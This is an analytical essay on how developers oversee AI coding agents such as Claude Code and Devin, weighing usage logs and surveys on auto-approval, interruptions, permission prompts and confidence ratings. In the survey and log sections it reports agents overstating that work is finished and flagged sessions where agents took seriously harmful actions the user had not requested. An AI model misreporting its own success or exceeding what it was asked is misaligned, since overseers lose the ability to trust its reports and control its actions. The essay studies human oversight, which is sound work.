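The testers in Anthropic's experiment had little to lose by approving a dangerous command, but developers who use coding agents on their own projects can lose data or days of work. Many of these developers have used the same product for months, so usage records and surveys can cover the long-term use that experiments leave out. The agents in these studies propose and carry out actions. They also change over time, mostly because companies replace the models behind them. They seldom display numerical confidence, so users have to judge them by how they behave.

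### Auto-approval and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them from Claude Code. Because Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, the researchers could follow users as they gained experience, measured by number of sessions. This part of the analysis covers only users who signed up after September 19, 2025.

The study measured how often people used full auto-approval and how often they interrupted the agent. It counted interruptions by turn. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

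| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

People gave the agent more freedom but also stopped it more often. Anthropic attributes both changes to a shift in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent.

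Greater use of auto-approval probably can't explain the whole rise in interruptions, from 5% of turns to 9%. If auto-approval covered 20% of turns at first and 40% later, and people's interruption rates with and without it stayed constant, they would have to interrupt 21% of turns with auto-approval and only 1% without it to produce that rise. A gap that large seems unlikely, so experienced users may also interrupt more often under the same settings, perhaps because they watch more closely or attempt harder tasks.

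Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself categorized, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user had received enough help to continue alone. Experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, but the records don't show whether they watched the other 91% and were satisfied or were doing something else.

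### Other explanations for the rise in auto-approval

Some of the rise may come from differences in who keeps using the product. Anthropic published the analysis five months after the first of these users signed up, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have liked auto-approval from the start. For example, if a fifth of new users' sessions come from enthusiasts who use auto-approval 40% of the time, and the rest come from people who use it 15% of the time, the overall rate is 20%. If only the enthusiasts reach 750 sessions, the rate among experienced users is 40%, even though nobody has changed their habits. Comparing the same people's early and late sessions would show how much of the rise this explains, but the published curve doesn't include that comparison.

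Habit could produce the same curve. At the time, Claude Code asked about each action by default, and Anthropic acknowledges that part of the change may be people adjusting the product to suit them. Someone who finds the prompts tedious can turn them off even if their trust in the agent hasn't grown.

Harder tasks could raise both figures, since approving every step of a long job is impractical and there is more to correct. Anthropic found a related pattern in agents its customers had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both percentages are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

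Users may also auto-approve more actions because the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the agent improved as much for customers, some of the rise in auto-approval may reflect justified trust. But the success rate could have doubled from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%, and the agent would need much more checking at 40% than at 90%. The success rate also depends on Claude's own judgment of which tasks were difficult and which had succeeded.

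### Objections after the agent has finished

Counting interruptions misses much of what users do to control an agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, about 69% of them with Claude Code. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the final code the agent wrote. But after about 46% of prompts, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. A user who lets the agent run may therefore still test the result.

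A language model identified these objections. The sample is also unusual because it consists of early adopters working on public projects, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. Sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely may be missing, so the agents probably look more successful than they were.

These logs also allow a rough comparison between how much agent-written code people kept and how safe it was. People kept 65% of the lines the agent produced in sessions where it wrote nearly all the code committed (saved) to the project, and 56% in sessions where people and the agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher rate could reflect better work or less scrutiny.

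A security scanner found about 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the first kind of session and 0.15 in the second. People therefore kept more of the agent's code in the sessions that produced more flagged vulnerabilities. This makes it more plausible that they kept more because they scrutinized it less, but doesn't establish it, because the projects may have differed and a scanner measures only one aspect of quality. The question is becoming more important because the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly everything rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

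### When the agent stops to ask

An agent that doesn't display its confidence can still signal uncertainty by asking a question. In 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its questions also increased faster with task complexity than users' interruptions did. The company says this suggests "some calibration about its own uncertainty", but warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

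Claude's more frequent questions on complex tasks are weak evidence that it knows when it is unsure. Complex tasks tend to have more steps, so an agent that asked a question every 50 steps, whatever its chance of success, would also ask more questions on them. They also involve more decisions that only the user can make. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Another 12% of stops were to request missing credentials or access, which an agent can do without being unsure, and 11% were to get approval before acting. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude presents a plan before making changes, may also affect how often it stops.

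Better evidence would come from comparing tasks of similar difficulty to see whether the agent tended to ask questions on those it would otherwise have failed and to go ahead on those it could do. The published records don't include that comparison, and in the tests described earlier, Claude models often overestimated their success on programming tasks.

Baumann and colleagues found far fewer questions. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it, the reverse of Anthropic's result. The two teams may have counted different things. Baumann and colleagues' example of a clarification is a call to Claude Code's tool for asking structured questions, so their count may leave out questions written as ordinary text. The two studies also covered different users and tasks. Until someone applies one definition to both sets of records, it isn't clear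 whether the agent or the user more often notices that the work needs a pause.

### Approval rates for commands and plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of its plans. The company thinks many users click through the prompts reflexively and review plans more carefully.

The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading and searching files need no approval and users can add rules allowing other actions. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether. The auto mode post gave an earlier approval rate of 93%. If the company calculated both figures the same way, refusals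 have fallen from 7% to 3%. The agent may have made fewer bad proposals, or people may have paid less attention to its proposals.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show overtrust. To judge an approval rate, we would need to know how many proposals deserved rejection. Suppose people should refuse 10 of every 1,000 permission prompts. A group that approves 97% refuses 30, which could include all 10 bad actions or none of them.

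If 100 of the 1,000 actions should be refused, people who approve 97% of them let at least 70 bad ones through. If the same share of plans, 10%, should be rejected, people who reject 39% turn down at least 29 good plans out of every 100. If 60% should be rejected, they accept at least 21 bad plans out of every 100.

A higher rejection rate for plans than for permission prompts doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, because a plan contains many steps and one objection can be enough to reject it. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual steps, whether they appear in a prompt or a plan. If a plan has 16 independent steps, the chance that the user accepts them all is 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, so the user rejects about 39% of plans. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for a change before work begins.

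Still, people do seem to intervene when an agent presents a plan. In the SWE-chat logs, the step that ends planning made up 0.1% of all the agents' tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Users can compare a plan with what they wanted, whereas a single shell command may mean little without the rest of the job.

Some harmful actions get past manual approval. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those where an automated check reviewed actions. The company doesn't give the corresponding rates for all sessions, so we can't use these figures to estimate how many ordinary approval prompts should be rejected.

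Changes to default settings will make future records harder to interpret. As the automated check replaces most approval prompts by default, a growing share of sessions without prompts will come from people who never chose to give up manual approval and whose trust in the agent may not have changed.

### What developers say they check

Surveys can ask about beliefs and reasons that the logs don't contain. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents, half of them daily. The researchers discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions they received, mostly because people had answered too quickly to be credible.

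The survey asked how often people approved seven types of agent action without close review. 64% said they often did this for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully didn't reliably review its actions as closely. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. Developers review code by inspecting a visible set of changes after the work is done, whereas approving a command requires them to predict what it will do, often in the middle of something else. Developers who inspected those sets of changes did report reviewing some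 of the riskier actions more closely.

Approving without close review isn't necessarily a mistake, since a familiar command may need only a glance, especially if it runs in an isolated copy of the project. The 61% therefore measures a habit that can cause trouble, not the number of bad decisions. Wu and colleagues also didn't ask about lists of pre-approved commands, which affect how many requests a person sees.

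Knowing about risks didn't seem to make people more careful. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. People who delegate more may also hear about more problems, or those who know the risks may rely on other precautions. A survey at one point in time can't show whether the knowledge or the approval habit came first.

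Consistent differences between developers also explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while average differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2%. If agents are much more reliable at some activities than others, well-calibrated users should give them more autonomy in those activities. The small effect of activity doesn't establish that users fail to do this, because about 70% of the variation remained unexplained. Some of it may arise because different developers trust their agents with different activities, for example because they use different products or work on different kinds of code.

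People sometimes rely on an agent's work without trusting it. Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 41% said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. For many of these agents, saying they have finished is the closest they come to stating confidence, and it sounds completely certain.

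Logs suggest a lower rate of false claims than the survey, though the measure is different. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. At that rate, someone with five sessions a day would see this about every 11 days. Transluce may have used a stricter definition than the survey's respondents, or people may remember these failures especially well.

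### Experience, habit and time pressure

*Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, helps explain why approval rates are hard to interpret. Its researchers interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time.

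Some of this change may come from seeing the agent work reliably. In the survey, 32% said they supervised an agent less closely after it had performed reliably several times, and 57% were more willing to grant a permission when they trusted the product or its maker. But one interviewee often approved requests without much thought when rushed, and others clicked through familiar prompts out of habit. The study therefore warns against treating repeated approvals as a preference. An assistant that learned its permission settings from these clicks could treat fatigue as trust and ask even less often.

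People also adjusted their checking to the risk. Three-quarters checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests, and 82% were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. An overall approval rate doesn't show these differences. Someone who quickly approves 97 harmless requests and thinks hard about three dangerous ones may be dividing their attention sensibly.

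The interviews also show that people can trust an agent in some respects and not others. One practitioner trusted the tool but added that this "doesn't mean it does what it claims to". In the survey, 63% doubted some of the actions that agents claimed to be taking, although 73% believed they fully understood the agent's behaviour. Someone with such doubts might still rely on an agent to produce useful work without believing its account of how it did so, and a single question about trust would not distinguish between the two.

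Self-reports are also a poor measure of attention. In the same survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. The questions differed, but it is hard to pay close attention to a request without reading it. Respondents may have described how they meant to behave, or how they behave when a request looks dangerous.

Usage logs record that a person approved an action, but they usually leave out what the person believed and whether the action was right. Surveys can reveal that someone approved a command because they were tired, but they rely on memory and can't establish how often the agent failed. Researchers could link the two by asking a random sample of users, just after an approval, how likely they thought the action was to succeed, and then checking what happened.

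### What people want before giving an agent more freedom

Wu and colleagues also asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability, such as getting the work right and understanding the project. In addition, 35% mentioned seeing what the agent was doing and why, 34% mentioned limits on what it could do, and 19% mentioned being able to contain or undo its mistakes. An answer could fall into several categories, and 59% included at least one of the last three.

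Limits and undo buttons can justify more autonomy even if the agent is no more reliable. In the model used earlier, a test causes a loss of 2 and an error causes a loss of 40, so a user should accept an action without testing it only if its chance of success is above 95%. If undoing most of the damage reduces the loss from an error to 8, the cut-off falls to 75%. A log would record this user granting more autonomy, although their estimate of the agent's reliability hadn't changed.

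In *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008) studied test users of CALO, an office assistant that learned and could act with some autonomy. They identified eight themes that strongly affected users' trust, and concluded that the ability to explain actions and results would address most of the users' concerns.

Developers in 2026 also want to know what their agents are doing, but they don't always use the explanations they get. In the permission study, 42% said they sometimes reduced or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. Many preferred information they could consult when needed, and 58% wanted lasting records such as audit logs. An agent that explains every step may overwhelm someone who uses it all day, though it may satisfy someone trying it out.

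The features people say they need to trust an agent may also differ from those that would make their trust accurate. Glass and colleagues were concerned that people wouldn't adopt such assistants without trusting them, so they looked for ways to remove obstacles to trust. But in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A satisfying explanation might likewise have made CALO users trust the assistant more without helping them notice its mistakes. Records of past successes and failures would more directly address reliability, the most common request in Wu and colleagues' survey.

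### A coding agent that displays its confidence

Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) describes a coding agent that, unusually, displays its confidence. Devin shows a green, yellow or red rating at the start of a session, after making a plan and when answering questions about the code. If the rating isn't green, Devin asks questions to improve its understanding. It waits for approval if it is unsure of its plan and otherwise goes ahead. This is similar to the calendar agent's action threshold, except that Cognition chooses the default cut-off, though users can still tell Devin to wait.

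Cognition reports that green sessions are twice as likely as red ones to end in a merged pull request, meaning that someone accepts the proposed code into the project. This suggests that the rating helps distinguish sessions that end in a merge from those that don't, but it is little evidence of calibration, because the merge rates could be 80% and 40%, or 20% and 10%. If they were 20% and 10%, a user who took green to mean that the work needed no checking would be wrong about most green sessions.

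The rating may also affect the outcome Cognition uses to judge its accuracy. A person who sees green might check the code less and merge it more readily, while someone who sees red might give up on a task that Devin could have finished. Both reactions would make the ratings look more accurate. To find out how much, the company could hide the rating from a random half of users, or ask independent reviewers to judge the finished code without seeing the colour.

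Users can raise Devin's confidence rating by answering its questions. Good answers should also improve the work, but Cognition doesn't report whether success rises as much as confidence does. If success rises less, a user's answers could turn the rating green on a doubtful task, and Devin would then start work without waiting for anyone to approve the plan.
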